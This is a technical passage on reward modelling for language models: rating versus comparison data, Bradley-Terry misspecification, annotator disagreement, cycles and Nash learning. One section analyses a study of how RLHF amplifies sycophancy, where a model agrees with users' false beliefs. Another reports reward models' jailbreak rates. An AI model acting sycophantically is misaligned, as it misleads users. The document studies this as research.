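If a model computes every category's probability from one latent score and shared cut-points, a higher latent score raises the average rating under any increasing set of numbers. The choice of numbers therefore changes only the size of the gaps between responses' averages, not their order. The developer can also use the latent score itself as the reward, which avoids both the need to number the categories and the compression at the top of the scale.

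The Ordinal Probabilistic Reward Model has no single latent score, so it can fit a preference perfectly and still give the less preferred response a higher reward when the reward is the average score. If one response always scores 5 and another scores 6 with probability 0.6 and 1 with probability 0.4, the second wins 60% of the time but averages 4. Using the most likely score instead would avoid the reversal in this example, but it produces many ties and lowered accuracy by 8.7 to 17.5 points in the paper's tests.

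Averaging is therefore a reasonable default for this model, but a developer can check how much the rewards depend on the numbering by stretching the top or bottom of the scale and rescoring held-out responses. This takes almost no computation, since the predicted probabilities stay the same. If many pairs change order, the rewards depend heavily on an arbitrary numbering, and asking people to choose directly between some of the affected responses would show which numbering fits their preferences better.

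## Comparisons against ratings: what happens when the same items are judged both ways

Developers often turn ratings into preference pairs, treating a response rated 5 as preferred to one rated 4, because Bradley-Terry training needs pairs and many datasets contain only ratings. But when people judge the same items in both formats, their ratings and comparisons often conflict. Some of the conflict comes from the format and some is ordinary noise. Experiments on reward models are even harder to interpret because they usually change the filtering or the training loss along with the format.

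### Scoring and comparing in seven tasks

In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) gave each of seven tasks to 100 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers, assigning each worker at random to score the items or to compare them. Scorers typed a number for every item, such as the distance in miles between two cities. The others saw pairs of items and chose the one with the larger value in each pair.

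The researchers then converted the scores into comparisons by checking which of two consecutive items each scorer had rated higher, and counted a tie as half an error. Five of the seven tasks had correct answers. For the other two, rating advertising taglines and rating image-search results, the "error" is how often people's answers contradicted one another.

In the 2014 paper's most striking result, people who compared distances between cities were wrong 17% of the time, while scores converted into comparisons were wrong 46% of the time, barely better than chance. The later journal version, Shah and colleagues' *Topology-dependent Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2016), lowers the 46% to 20% and revises several other figures. The table uses the journal version.

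| Task | Error, comparing | Error, converted scores | Median time, comparing | Median time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 17% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 20% | 84 s | 144 s |
| Spelling mistakes | 40% | 42% | 316 s | 525 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 29% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Taglines | 44% | 42% | 251 s | 342 s |
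| Search results | 31% | 35% | 105 s | 185 s |

With about 50 people in each group and a limited number of items per person, differences of two to four points could easily be due to chance. Comparing was clearly more accurate for circles and probably for piano notes. The converted scores were slightly more consistent in the tagline task, which is the closest of the tasks to judging a chatbot's writing.

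Scoring all the items in a task took 1.4 to 2.3 times as long as comparing them in pairs. If each item appeared in only one pair, comparing required half as many answers, and the time per answer was about the same, with scoring one item taking 0.7 to 1.1 times as long as comparing two.

### Why converted scores can be noisier

If people compared two items by privately scoring each one and subtracting, direct comparisons could never be more accurate than comparisons computed from their scores. This follows from the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, which states that no manipulation of data can add information to it.

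Let σc and σ be the standard deviations of the noise in one score and in one direct comparison. The difference between two independent scores has noise of √2 σc, so if people compared by subtracting scores, σ would equal 1.41σc and both columns of errors would match. If all the pairs of circles differed by the same amount and the noise was normal, error rates of 6% and 17% would mean that the converted scores contained 1.6 times as much noise as the direct comparisons.

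The journal version concludes that σ is typically below √2 σc. The 2015 version by Shah and colleagues made the stronger claim that σ is below σc, which doesn't follow. The calculation used for the circles gives σc ≈ 0.8σ for the city distances, so one score was less noisy than one comparison, but the difference between two scores was noisier.

People can see which of two circles is bigger when they are side by side, without estimating the area of either. Scorers also round their answers, which creates ties. If the same person scores both items and always guesses high by the same amount, the bias cancels when we subtract one score from the other. It does not cancel if the scorer drifts during the task or if different people score the two items, as can happen when a developer builds pairs from existing ratings.

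### When comparing is the better choice

The 2014 paper also asks which format gives more accurate estimates for the same number of judgements. Suppose there are n judgements spread evenly over d items (or over all pairs of them), the noise is normal, and the utilities average zero and lie between −B and B. The theorem concerns the minimax error, which is the worst-case average squared error of the best possible estimator. Per item, it is

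scores: dσc² / n

comparisons: between 0.0008κ dσ² / n and (5/κ²) dσ² / n

where κ = Φ(2B/σ)(1 − Φ(2B/σ)) and Φ is the standard normal curve. Both errors depend on d and n in the same way, so these cancel, and the choice of format depends only on the two noise levels and B. Comparisons are certain to be better if 5σ²/κ² is less than σc², and scores are certain to be better if σc² is less than 0.0008κσ².

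These two conditions are far apart. If B and σ are both 1, κ is 0.022, and the theorem guarantees an advantage for comparisons only if σc is above 100, and for scores only if σc is below 0.004. The journal version keeps the same form but leaves the constants unspecified, so the theorem can't show which method is better in any realistic case.

The standard large-sample formula for maximum likelihood gives a more useful threshold. For many items of similar utility, the squared error from comparisons is about 0.79dσ²/n, so comparisons are more accurate than scores when the score noise σc is above 0.89σ. If people compared items by subtracting two scores, σc would be 0.71σ, and comparisons would have 1.57 times the squared error of scores. When the items in a pair are typically 2σ apart, the threshold rises to nearly 2σ, because people pick the better item almost every time and their choices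 give little information about the size of the gap.

These thresholds assume that a score and a comparison cost the same. Shah and colleagues suggest measuring the noise with a small pilot on items with known true values. For responses without a true value, a developer could have the same people repeat some judgements in each format, although this would miss any bias they repeat.

The researchers also estimated the true values in three tasks by pooling the answers of five scorers or five comparers, and repeated this 100 times with different people. The squared error was nearly the same for spelling mistakes (0.350 with scores and 0.358 with comparisons), but comparisons gave a lower error for piano notes (0.444 against 0.508) and distances (0.168 against 0.330). Comparisons also ordered the items more accurately in all three tasks.

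The result for distances is doubtful. The order of the pooled scores had a Kendall correlation of 0.085 with the true order, on a scale where 1 is the same order and 0 is no relation. That corresponds to 46% of pairs in the wrong order, which matches the individual error rate that the journal version corrected to 20%. Pooling five people who each get 20% of pairs wrong should give a much better order. Either a few extreme guesses distorted the averages, or these results predate the correction, since they are identical in the 2014 paper and the journal version.

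### Converting ratings on a short scale

Ratings of chatbot responses usually have only five or seven levels, so converting them to comparisons produces many ties. Suppose people's opinions of two responses have latent means of 4 and 3 and a standard deviation of 1, and the cut-points are again at 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5. The better response gets the higher rating 63% of the time, the two tie 22% of the time, and the worse response gets the higher rating 15% of the time.

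If people instead compared their unrounded opinions, they would choose the better response 76% of the time. After the developer converts the ratings to pairs and drops the ties, the better response wins 81% of the remaining pairs. The fitted Bradley-Terry gap is therefore 1.45, about a quarter larger than the 1.15 from direct comparison. If both latent means were two points higher, the two ratings would tie 66% of the time, and conversion would discard most of the data on good responses.

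Pairs converted from ratings also share errors. Rating five responses to one prompt yields ten pairs, and one careless rating affects four of them. Treating the ten pairs as separate judgements gives that rating too much influence.

### Ratings and comparisons of chatbot responses

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected independent ratings and comparisons of responses from Alpaca-7B, a small language model. Annotators rated single responses from 1 to 7, or chose between two responses, with "equal" as a third option. The table compares the human ratings with the human choices for 500 pairs.

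| | Compared as equal | First preferred | Second preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal ratings | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
| First rated higher | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| Second rated higher | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

The paper's main claim is that the two formats disagree about 60% of the time (they agree on 40.6% of pairs). But in most of these disagreements, which make up 45% of all pairs, one format gives a tie and the other a preference. The formats favour opposite responses in only 14.2% of pairs, or about a third of those with a preference in both formats. Ties are more common with ratings (40.8%) than with comparisons (30.9%), as we would expect from a short scale on which about 80% of responses scored above 4.

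It's also unclear how much of the disagreement comes from the format. Bansal and colleagues measured how well a fourth annotator's comparisons agreed with the majority of three others, counting a tie against a preference as half an agreement, and found 62.7% agreement. By the same rule, the ratings and comparisons in the table agree 63.1% of the time. Changing the format therefore seems to add little disagreement beyond that between people who use the same format. Neither figure is high, since random answers with the frequencies in the table would agree 56% of the time.

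Bansal and colleagues argue that annotators value different qualities when rating than when comparing. They report in their abstract that people rate dense responses higher but prefer accuracy when they compare. In an example they discuss, however, the people comparing preferred a response for its density, while the people rating penalised it for the same quality. They also report that the pairs on which ratings and comparisons conflicted were closer in quality and that annotators disagreed more about them, which is consistent with ordinary noise. A better test would have each person judge the same pair twice in each format, to compare disagreement between formats with disagreement within one.

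The researchers collected a much larger set of judgements from OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo. It gave ties even more often, in 57.4% of pairs with ratings and 47.1% with comparisons. Its ratings and comparisons favoured opposite responses in 8.9% of pairs. For the comparisons, the researchers asked about every pair in both orders and recorded a tie if the preference changed, so some of those ties are order effects.

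This check doubled the price of a comparison. The 24,600 ratings cost $150, about 0.6 cents each, and the 46,500 comparisons cost $600, about 1.3 cents each. Five responses also need five ratings but form ten pairs, so comparing every pair cost four times as much as rating every response.

Two reward models were trained on the AI judgements, one by regression on the ratings and one by Bradley-Terry on the comparisons without ties. Each model then picked the best of 64 Alpaca responses to each of 553 new prompts. When people compared Alpaca's responses with those of DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model, unselected responses won 33.9% of the time, the rating model's choices 39.2%, and the comparison model's 45.1%. When people rated the responses instead, the rating model's choices gained 5.0 points over unselected responses and the comparison model's gained 4.3.

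Bansal and colleagues conclude that evaluation favours the reward model trained in the same format, but their evidence supports this only for comparisons. With 553 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about two points, so the comparison model's lead of 5.9 points is probably real, while the rating model's lead of 0.7 points could easily be noise. The pattern persisted when the researchers converted the ratings into pairs, which suggests that it comes from the labels rather than the loss. A developer who tests a reward model only with comparisons could therefore overestimate the advantage of training on comparisons.

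### HelpSteer2: rating first, then comparing

Wang and colleagues designed HelpSteer2-Preference to compare regression with Bradley-Terry on the same prompts and responses. Three to five annotators first rated both responses to a prompt on five attributes, then graded their preference and wrote a justification for it. The correlation between the preference and the difference in helpfulness ratings was 0.90, but annotators probably tried to keep their preferences consistent with the ratings they had just given.

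In the data from Wang and colleagues, the two formats conflict over ties much less often than in the data from Bansal and colleagues. About 27% of the pairs had equal helpfulness ratings, and annotators had a consistent preference in 45.5% of these, or 12% of all pairs. In another 7.4% of pairs, the ratings differed but the overall preference was zero. These conflicts total about 20% of pairs, against 45% in the other study. Wang and colleagues asked the same people for both judgements, but they also removed outlying answers and averaged the rest, so the difference can't be attributed only to using the same people.

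The 45.5% also overstates how often individual annotators preferred one of two responses that they had rated the same, because the ratings in the dataset are rounded averages. If three annotators rate one response 3, 3 and 4 and another 3, 3 and 2, both averages round to 3, even though the first is higher. Keeping the unrounded averages would recover some of the preferences lost to rounding.

The filters described earlier removed 10% of the tasks for wide disagreement and every pair whose overall preference was zero, leaving 6,766 pairs for training. The Bradley-Terry models trained on these pairs for one pass. The regression models trained for two passes on the ratings, including the ratings of tied responses. The prompts came from the same source, but the amounts of data were not matched.

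All the models in the next table started from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. The scores are for RewardBench.

| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness | 93.0 |
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 91.5 |
| Bradley-Terry with margins | 91.5 |
| Bradley-Terry with weights | 92.7 |
| Regression, then plain Bradley-Terry | 92.7 |
| Regression, then Bradley-Terry with margins | 93.0 |
| Regression, then Bradley-Terry with weights | 93.7 |
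| The same, with extrapolation | 94.1 |

Regression and the best Bradley-Terry model trained from scratch differ by only 0.3 points. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format matters little if the loss uses all the information in the annotations. The plain Bradley-Terry loss, which ignores the grades, scores 1.5 points below regression. But using the grades doesn't guarantee an improvement, since the margin loss also uses them and does no better than the plain loss.

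Small differences in the table deserve caution. RewardBench has 2,985 tasks, so a score near 93% has a sampling error of about half a point. For every method, the researchers also tested several saved versions of the model and reported the one with the highest RewardBench score. Extrapolation pushes the model's parameters further in the direction they moved during the second stage of training. The researchers chose the size of this push from 28 candidates, so some of its 0.4-point gain may be luck.

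### Separating format, filtering and loss

Wang and colleagues changed one part of their best method at a time, before extrapolation.

| Change | Score |
|---|---|
| None (regression, then Bradley-Terry with weights) | 93.7 |
| Keep the tasks on which annotators differed widely | 92.7 |
| Keep those tasks and average all the annotations | 92.3 |
| Replace the direct comparisons with converted ratings | 92.9 |
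| Train with Bradley-Terry first, then regression | 92.2 |

Filtering accounts for 1.4 points, and using direct comparisons instead of converted ratings accounts for 0.8. The choice between the weighted and plain losses makes a difference of about one point.

The test of converted ratings also doesn't compare the two formats directly, because the model had already trained on these ratings in the regression stage. Converting them into pairs gave it almost nothing new to learn, while the direct comparisons contained new judgements. The result shows that comparisons add information to ratings. Finding out which format is better on its own would have required training a Bradley-Terry model from scratch on each.

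A DPO test comes closer to this because both runs started from the same language model and used the same plain loss. The table shows the results on three chatbot benchmarks.

| Training data | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 8.22 | 38.1 | 55.7 |
| Converted ratings | 8.61 | 32.6 | 47.7 |
| Direct comparisons | 8.66 | 40.4 | 52.8 |

Direct comparisons led by 7.8 points on AlpacaEval 2.0, over three times the standard error of the difference, and by 5.1 points on Arena Hard. This is the study's best evidence for asking people to compare. But it doesn't isolate the effect of the format, because annotators made the comparisons after the ratings and had to write a justification. Someone who has already examined both responses closely may give a better second judgement in any format. On Arena Hard, both runs also ended below the starting model,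 so the lead there reflects a smaller decline.

A cleaner experiment would randomly assign annotators to rate or compare the same responses, spend the same amount on each format, and apply the same rule for dropping disputed items. It would then train three reward models, using regression on the ratings, Bradley-Terry on the ratings converted to comparisons, and Bradley-Terry on the direct comparisons. The difference between the first two would show the combined effect of converting the ratings and changing the loss function, and the difference between the last two would show the effect of the feedback format. Testing all three on both held-out ratings and held-out comparisons would reveal any advantage a model gets from being tested in the format it was trained on.

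### Regression on smaller models

*A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* found a large lead for regression over Bradley-Terry, which appears to conflict with the near tie at 70 billion parameters. The study trained reward models from 40 chat models with 0.5 to 10.3 billion parameters, using the same HelpSteer2 ratings and comparisons. It tried ten learning rates for each method, so poor tuning of one method is an unlikely explanation.

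However, the study used the plain Bradley-Terry loss, which ignores the grades. Its regression models trained for two passes on ratings of five attributes per response, while the Bradley-Terry models trained for one pass on a single choice per pair. With two responses to each of about 10,000 prompts, there were roughly 100,000 ratings, compared with 6,766 choices. The researchers also picked the weights for combining the five predicted attributes by testing them on held-out comparisons from HelpSteer2-Preference, so the regression models benefited from both kinds of data.

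In the closest equivalent comparison at 70 billion parameters, five-attribute regression leads plain Bradley-Terry by 0.9 points. Smaller models may need more labels to learn what a good response looks like, which would explain why the extra ratings help them more. Training the small models with the weighted loss, or with regression on helpfulness alone, would show how much of the lead remains when the two methods use more similar information.

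### Training on both formats

The order of training matters when a developer combines the formats. Wang and colleagues found that regression followed by weighted Bradley-Terry scored 93.7, but the reverse order scored 92.2, below regression alone. They attribute the lower score to a mismatch in scale. Bradley-Terry rewards can run from about −35 to 5, while the ratings run from 0 to 4, so regression starts with very large errors when it comes second. Rescaling the rewards to match the ratings before the second stage might solve this, but they did not report trying it.

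Training with regression first and Bradley-Terry second, the order that worked, loses the fixed scale that regression provides. After the Bradley-Terry stage and extrapolation, rewards on RewardBench responses ranged from −33.5 to 2.7, and a response with a reward of −15 was equally likely to be preferred or rejected. A developer who wants to filter responses by an absolute standard should therefore keep a copy of the regression model.

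Training on both formats at once can preserve the rating scale. *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) attaches two output layers to one language model. One layer gives a single reward and is trained on pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss, and the other predicts attribute ratings and is trained with squared error. Training minimises the sum of the two losses, so both formats shape the shared representation. The pairs and the ratings can come from different prompts.

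The main experiments used Gemma 2B with 80,000 preference pairs from the Skywork dataset and ratings from HelpSteer2. The researchers kept only the rated responses that also appeared in the pairs, so the ratings added labels but no new text. They then used prompts from a different dataset to test the reward models, either by training a language model with them or by having them select the best of up to 405 responses. A larger reward model judged the results.

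The joint model did better than Bradley-Terry alone and two separately trained models whose scores the researchers combined. The second comparison is more informative because the separate models had the same labels, so the joint model's advantage must come from sharing a representation. In the best-of-n test, the combined separate models did worse than Bradley-Terry alone because the weak rating model weakened the combined score.

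Zhang and colleagues support the method with a theorem that the average predicted attribute rating is at least c × (Bradley-Terry reward) − ε, where c and ε are constants and c is not negative. They infer that a high reward ensures reasonable quality on the attributes. But the theorem assumes that the internal features are bounded, so both scores are bounded too, and a large enough ε makes the inequality true for any two such output layers. The bound is useful only if ε is small compared with the differences between responses, and the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

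The experiments support joint training better than the theorem does. The Bradley-Terry layer alone worked about as well as the average of both layers, so the ratings had already improved the shared representation. Adding preference pairs to the ratings also helped a 7-billion-parameter model outscore a 70-billion-parameter baseline with the same rating data. A developer can therefore use the Bradley-Terry layer to choose between responses to one prompt and the rating layer to filter by an absolute standard. One pass through the network computes both, so using the second layer adds almost no computation.

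## When no single utility explains the choices

Bradley-Terry training gives every response a reward even when no set of utilities could have produced the choices. In that case the model is misspecified, and collecting more data of the same kind doesn't fix it. The fitted rewards depend on which pairs the developer showed annotators, and they can rank a response below one that it beats in direct comparisons.

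### The closest fit on the sampled pairs

Suppose people choose A over B, B over C and A over C 90% of the time each, which is odds of 9 to 1 for each pair. Under Bradley-Terry, the odds for A over C must be the product of the other two, 81 to 1, or a choice rate of 98.8%, so no utilities can reproduce all three rates.

Maximum likelihood finds the closest fit instead. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that the expected Bradley-Terry loss is a constant plus a weighted average of Kullback-Leibler divergences, one for each pair. If people choose the first response with probability p and the model predicts q, the divergence is

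p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

It is zero when q equals p, and large when the model is nearly certain of a choice that people often don't make. Each pair's weight is its share of the comparisons in the dataset, so common pairs have more influence on the fit.

| Comparisons in the data | Fitted gap between neighbours | Predicted rate for neighbours | Predicted rate for A over C |
|---|---|---|---|
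| A with B and B with C only | 2.20 | 90.0% | 98.8% |
| All three pairs equally often | 1.63 | 83.7% | 96.3% |
| A with C ten times as often as each other pair | 1.18 | 76.5% | 91.4% |

The annotators are the same in all three rows, yet the fitted gap almost halves. In the first row, the model fits every compared pair perfectly and errs only on the pair nobody compared. The fit to the compared pairs is perfect whenever the comparisons form no closed loop, for example when each response appears in only one pair. Reward-modelling data are usually like this, so the misfit appears only because the reward model has to give similar responses similar scores.

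*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves the general result that if Bradley-Terry can't capture the preferences exactly, the best-fitting reward depends on the distribution from which the developer samples responses. Two teams with the same prompts and annotators could therefore learn different rewards because their language models wrote different responses.

Pukdee and colleagues checked the theory in a simulation. They took choices that followed Bradley-Terry and altered them so that no utilities fitted them exactly, while keeping the closest fit the same. With 131,072 comparisons, the learned rewards were near that closest fit for both sets of choices. The predicted choice rates were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points for the original choices and 6.6 for the altered ones. With 128 comparisons, the errors were 6.9 and 10.2 points. More data therefore reduced both errors,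 but the error remained larger where the model was wrong.

### Lapses, uneven noise and the wrong curve

The 90% example could come from annotators who always know which response is better but click at random a fifth of the time. Half of the random clicks are right, so the better response wins 90% of the time no matter how much better it is.

Occasional lapses make wide utility gaps look narrower. If people follow Bradley-Terry but click at random 10% of the time, a fitted Bradley-Terry model estimates true gaps of 1, 2 and 4 as 0.89, 1.68 and 2.65, and it can't estimate a gap above 2.94 for any pair compared directly. This can reverse an order when the pairs are uneven. Suppose A, B, D and C have utilities of 4, 3.5, 2 and 0, and annotators compare only A with C, B with D, and D with C. The model places A 2.65 above C. It places B 1.30 above D and D 1.68 above C, so B is 2.98 above C and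 ranks higher than A. A developer can allow for lapses by modeling the choice probability as λ/2 + (1 − λ)F(g) and estimating the lapse rate λ from pairs with an obvious winner.

Using the logistic curve when the noise is normal matters much less. For three items with utilities of 2, 1 and 0, Thurstone's Case V gives the better item a choice rate of 84.1% between neighbours and 97.7% between the extremes. Bradley-Terry, fitted to equal numbers of each pair, predicts similar rates of 84.9% and 96.9%.

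Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) show in *Distributional Preference Learning* that fitted rewards can rank responses by average utility even when the model assumes the wrong curve for choice probabilities. This happens if every pair is equally common and the noise is independent with the same distribution for every response.

Bradley-Terry can rank responses differently from their mean utilities when some responses divide opinion more than others. Suppose X has a mean utility of 1.2 and a noise standard deviation of 3, while Y and Z have means of 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 0.5. With independent normal noise, people choose X over Y 52.6% of the time, X over Z 65.3% and Y over Z 92.1%. X has the highest mean and wins both of its comparisons, but Bradley-Terry scores Y 0.33 above X because Y beats Z much more often than X does, which outweighs Y's narrow loss to X.

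### Annotators who want different things

Annotators with different tastes cause the same problem. Siththaranjan and colleagues use "hidden context" to mean anything that influences a choice but is missing from the reward model's input. The most common example is the annotator's identity. They prove that if every pair is equally common and the rewards are free parameters, Bradley-Terry ranks responses by their average win rate against the others. This rule is known in voting theory as the Borda count.

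This follows because, in a fitted Bradley-Terry model, each response's expected number of wins equals its actual number. A response with a higher reward has a better predicted chance against every opponent, so it must also have more wins.

Suppose 60% of annotators rank three responses X, Y, Z and the other 40% rank them Y, Z, X, and nobody makes mistakes. X then beats both Y and Z by 60 to 40, and Y beats Z unanimously. The average win rates are 60% for X, 70% for Y and 20% for Z, so the model puts Y first, with a reward 0.30 higher than X's. Removing Z, which no annotator ranks first, reverses this order and puts X's reward 0.41 above Y's.

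Putting Y first may be reasonable, because Y is everyone's first or second choice, while X is the last choice of 40%. But the developer never chose this compromise, and annotators can manipulate the result. If X's supporters falsely choose Z over Y, Y's win rate falls to 40%, Z's rises to 50%, and X comes first.

Win rates also don't measure how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college in the United States. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a federal grant for poorer students. If 80% of users want an answer without the grant and 20% want one with it, the Bradley-Terry score for leaving it out is higher by log 4, or 1.39. Suppose leaving it out is worth 1 unit to each richer student and including it is worth 10 to each poorer one. Including it then has the higher average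 utility, 2.0 against 0.8.

Regression on accurate reports of these utilities would identify the option with the higher average utility. No method can do this from the choices alone, because the votes would still split 80 to 20 if the grant were worth only half a unit to the poorer students. But giving more weight to strong preferences can let a small group with extreme views decide the outcome.

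Restricting the form of the reward can produce a ranking that contradicts even a unanimous preference. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) presents a proof by Ge and colleagues for rewards that are weighted sums of features. In their example, every voter prefers one response to another with nearly the same features. Four other responses largely determine the feature weights, and those weights give the preferred response a lower reward than the other. The two responses differ so little that ranking them in the wrong order adds almost nothing to the loss.

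### Cycles

In a cycle, people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) explains that cycles arise when different attributes decide different comparisons. Suppose A is the shortest and least accurate response, C is the longest and most accurate, and B is in between. Someone who can't see small differences in accuracy will choose the shorter response in the close pairs, A over B and B over C. The difference in accuracy between A and C is obvious, so the same person chooses C over A.

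A group can also have cyclic preferences when no member does. If a third of annotators rank the responses A, B, C, a third B, C, A and a third C, A, B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C and two thirds prefer C to A.

The order Bradley-Terry gives the three responses depends entirely on how often each pair is compared. With equal numbers of each pair, it gives all three the same reward. If the A-B and B-C pairs each appear twice as often as the A-C pair, it puts A 0.17 above B and B 0.17 above C. It then predicts that 58% of people will choose A over C, when only 33% do.

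### A fitted reward that favours the other group

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, construct a case in which misspecification changes which kind of answer gets the higher average reward. Sycophancy here means agreeing with a user's false belief. Of four responses to a prompt, a and b agree with the user, and c and d correct the mistake. The language model writes them 10%, 50%, 30% and 10% of the time, and these frequencies also determine how often each pair appears in the data. The table shows how often people choose the row's response over the column's.

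| | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 49.1% | 41.4% | 12.6% |
| b | | 35.6% | 98.0% |
| c | | | 5.6% |

No utilities fit these rates. The rates for a over c and c over d imply that people would choose a over d 4.0% of the time, but the table has 12.6%. The majority choices also form a cycle, since most people choose c over b, b over d and d over c.

Shapira and colleagues measure annotators' bias as the average log-odds that they prefer an agreeing response to a correcting one, weighted by how often the language model writes each. Here the average is 0.316 in favour of agreeing. If the Bradley-Terry model were correct, the fitted rewards would average exactly this much higher for agreeing responses. Instead, they average 0.066 higher for correcting ones.

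Which group deserves the higher reward depends on how one measures preference. People choose the correcting response in 51.6% of comparisons between the two groups, and the fitted model reproduces this share exactly because it matches total wins. The average log-odds favor the other group, mainly because b beats d almost unanimously. Both measures are reasonable summaries of the same votes and would agree if Bradley-Terry held, so the reversal comes partly from the choice of summary.

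The fitted rewards also depend on how often each pair is compared. If annotators compared all six pairs equally often, the rewards would favour agreeing responses by an average of 0.30, using the same response frequencies as before, and d would rise from last place to a close second.

Shapira and colleagues also prove that the fitted reward gap between the groups is at least the average log-odds minus ε/(δ(1 − δ)), where ε is the average error in the predicted choice rates between the groups and all actual and predicted rates are between δ and 1 − δ. If all the rates were between 20% and 80%, an average error below five percentage points would be small enough to preserve an advantage of 0.316. In the example, ε is about 0.17 and δ is 0.02, so the subtracted term is about 8.8 and the bound does not guarantee that the advantage is preserved.

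### What pairwise choices hide about groups

Raheja and Pochhi report a result by Qin and colleagues that pairwise choices alone can't identify the distribution of preferences among annotators, and that rankings of three or more responses are necessary. A developer who suspects that annotators fall into groups, and wants to find those groups from their choices, would therefore need such rankings.

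Even unlimited pairwise data can't distinguish some populations with different preferences. If half the population gives A, B and C utilities of 2, 1 and 0, and the other half gives them 0, 1 and 2, every pair splits evenly. The same happens if the first half's utilities are 20, 10 and 0 and the second half's are the reverse, or if nobody has any preference. Adding more responses to compare doesn't help if the two halves also have opposite opinions of those.

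Rankings can distinguish two groups with opposite preferences from people with no preference, because each ranking records several of one person's preferences. People with no preference put B first a third of the time. For the first pair of groups, the Plackett-Luce model predicts that B comes first 24.5% of the time. If one group instead has utilities of 20, 10 and 0 for A, B and C, and the other has the reverse, B almost never comes first, because nearly everyone ranks the responses A, B, C or C, B, A.

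Several pairwise choices by the same person can together reveal a ranking if the dataset records who made them. For example, someone who chooses A over B and then B over C has ranked all three, provided their preferences are consistent. Many public datasets lose this information because they omit annotator identities, which are easy to keep.

### Mixtures and reward distributions

A mixture model gives each group its own reward function and estimates the groups' sizes. Raheja and Pochhi mention a version of DPO that uses expectation-maximisation, a standard method for fitting mixtures. The method alternates between estimating how likely each annotator is to belong to each group and refitting each group's rewards with annotators weighted by these probabilities. Suppose two groups make up 60% and 40% of annotators, and one annotator's choices have a probability of 0.5 under the first group's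 rewards and 0.1 under the second's. The annotator then belongs to the first group with probability 0.30/(0.30 + 0.04), or 88%.

The method needs rankings or several choices from each annotator, and every added group leaves less data per reward function. The developer must also decide how to combine the groups' rewards if one language model will serve everyone. Rawat cites MaxMin-RLHF, which uses an egalitarian rule. This rule still weighs one group against another, but it does so explicitly, whereas ordinary Bradley-Terry training applies the Borda count without anyone having chosen it.

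Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a less demanding method. Their reward model predicts a distribution of utilities for each response, either a normal distribution with its own mean and variance or probabilities for a set of evenly spaced values. They train it in much the same way as the Ordinal Probabilistic Reward Model, by comparing random draws from the two responses' distributions. The predicted distribution should be wide where hidden context matters.

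They tested this on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data, in which some annotators chose the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. Jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into answering harmful requests, put these two aims in conflict. The jailbreak rate in the table is the share of these prompts for which the reward model scores a harmful answer above a safe one. The cautious versions use the 1st percentile of each distribution as the reward instead of the mean.

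| Reward model | Training data | Jailbreak rate | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Helpful | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary | Harmless | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Normal distribution, mean | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Normal distribution, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Separate values, mean | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Separate values, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

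All of the improvement came from the cautious rule, because both distributional models did worse than the ordinary one when they used the mean as the reward. The best version almost halved the jailbreak rate but lowered accuracy by two points. Caution suits this problem because a harmful answer that some annotators like is worse than a dull one. It would be a poor rule for matters of taste such as poetry, where it would favour responses that nobody objects to.

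The distributions also indicated that the data mixed two aims. The researchers calculated r², the share of the variation in utility that the response explains. For the normal model, r² was 0.89 on the helpful data, 0.77 on the harmless data and 0.53 on both together. For the other model, the figures were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Because 0.53 came from mixed data in one model and single-aim data in the other, a developer can compare r² between datasets within one kind of model but can't use the same threshold for every model.

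The loss also wrongly draws the two utilities independently, although the same person judges both responses. In the example with X, Y and Z, suppose each annotator gives utilities of 3, 2 and 1 to their first, second and third choices. Y then has a utility of 2 for 60% of people and 3 for the rest, while Z has a utility of 1 for that same 60% and 2 for the rest. Everyone prefers Y to Z, but independent draws put Y ahead only 88% of the time, counting each tie as half a win. To fit the unanimous choice, the model must distort the distributions it is supposed to estimate.

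### Preferences without a utility

Cycles require a different approach, because no reward can represent them. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* uses a preference model that takes two responses as input and predicts which one people will choose. It then seeks a language model whose responses people prefer at least half the time to those of any other language model. In game theory, this is a Nash equilibrium between two players who each try to write the preferred response.

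In the cycle with three equal groups, the equilibrium is to write A, B and C a third of the time each. In the sycophancy example, it is to write b 42% of the time, c 45%, d 13% and a never. These proportions depend only on the choice rates in the table, so how often each pair appears in the data does not affect them, as long as the preference model learns every rate accurately.

The main drawback is that each response no longer has a single score. To pick the best of 64 responses, a developer would have to compare them with one another, which takes 2,016 predictions for all the pairs instead of 64 scores. The developer also can't reject responses that score below a quality threshold. The preference model must learn the rates for many more combinations of responses, because it lacks the Bradley-Terry assumption that the rates for A over B and B over C determine the rate for A over C.

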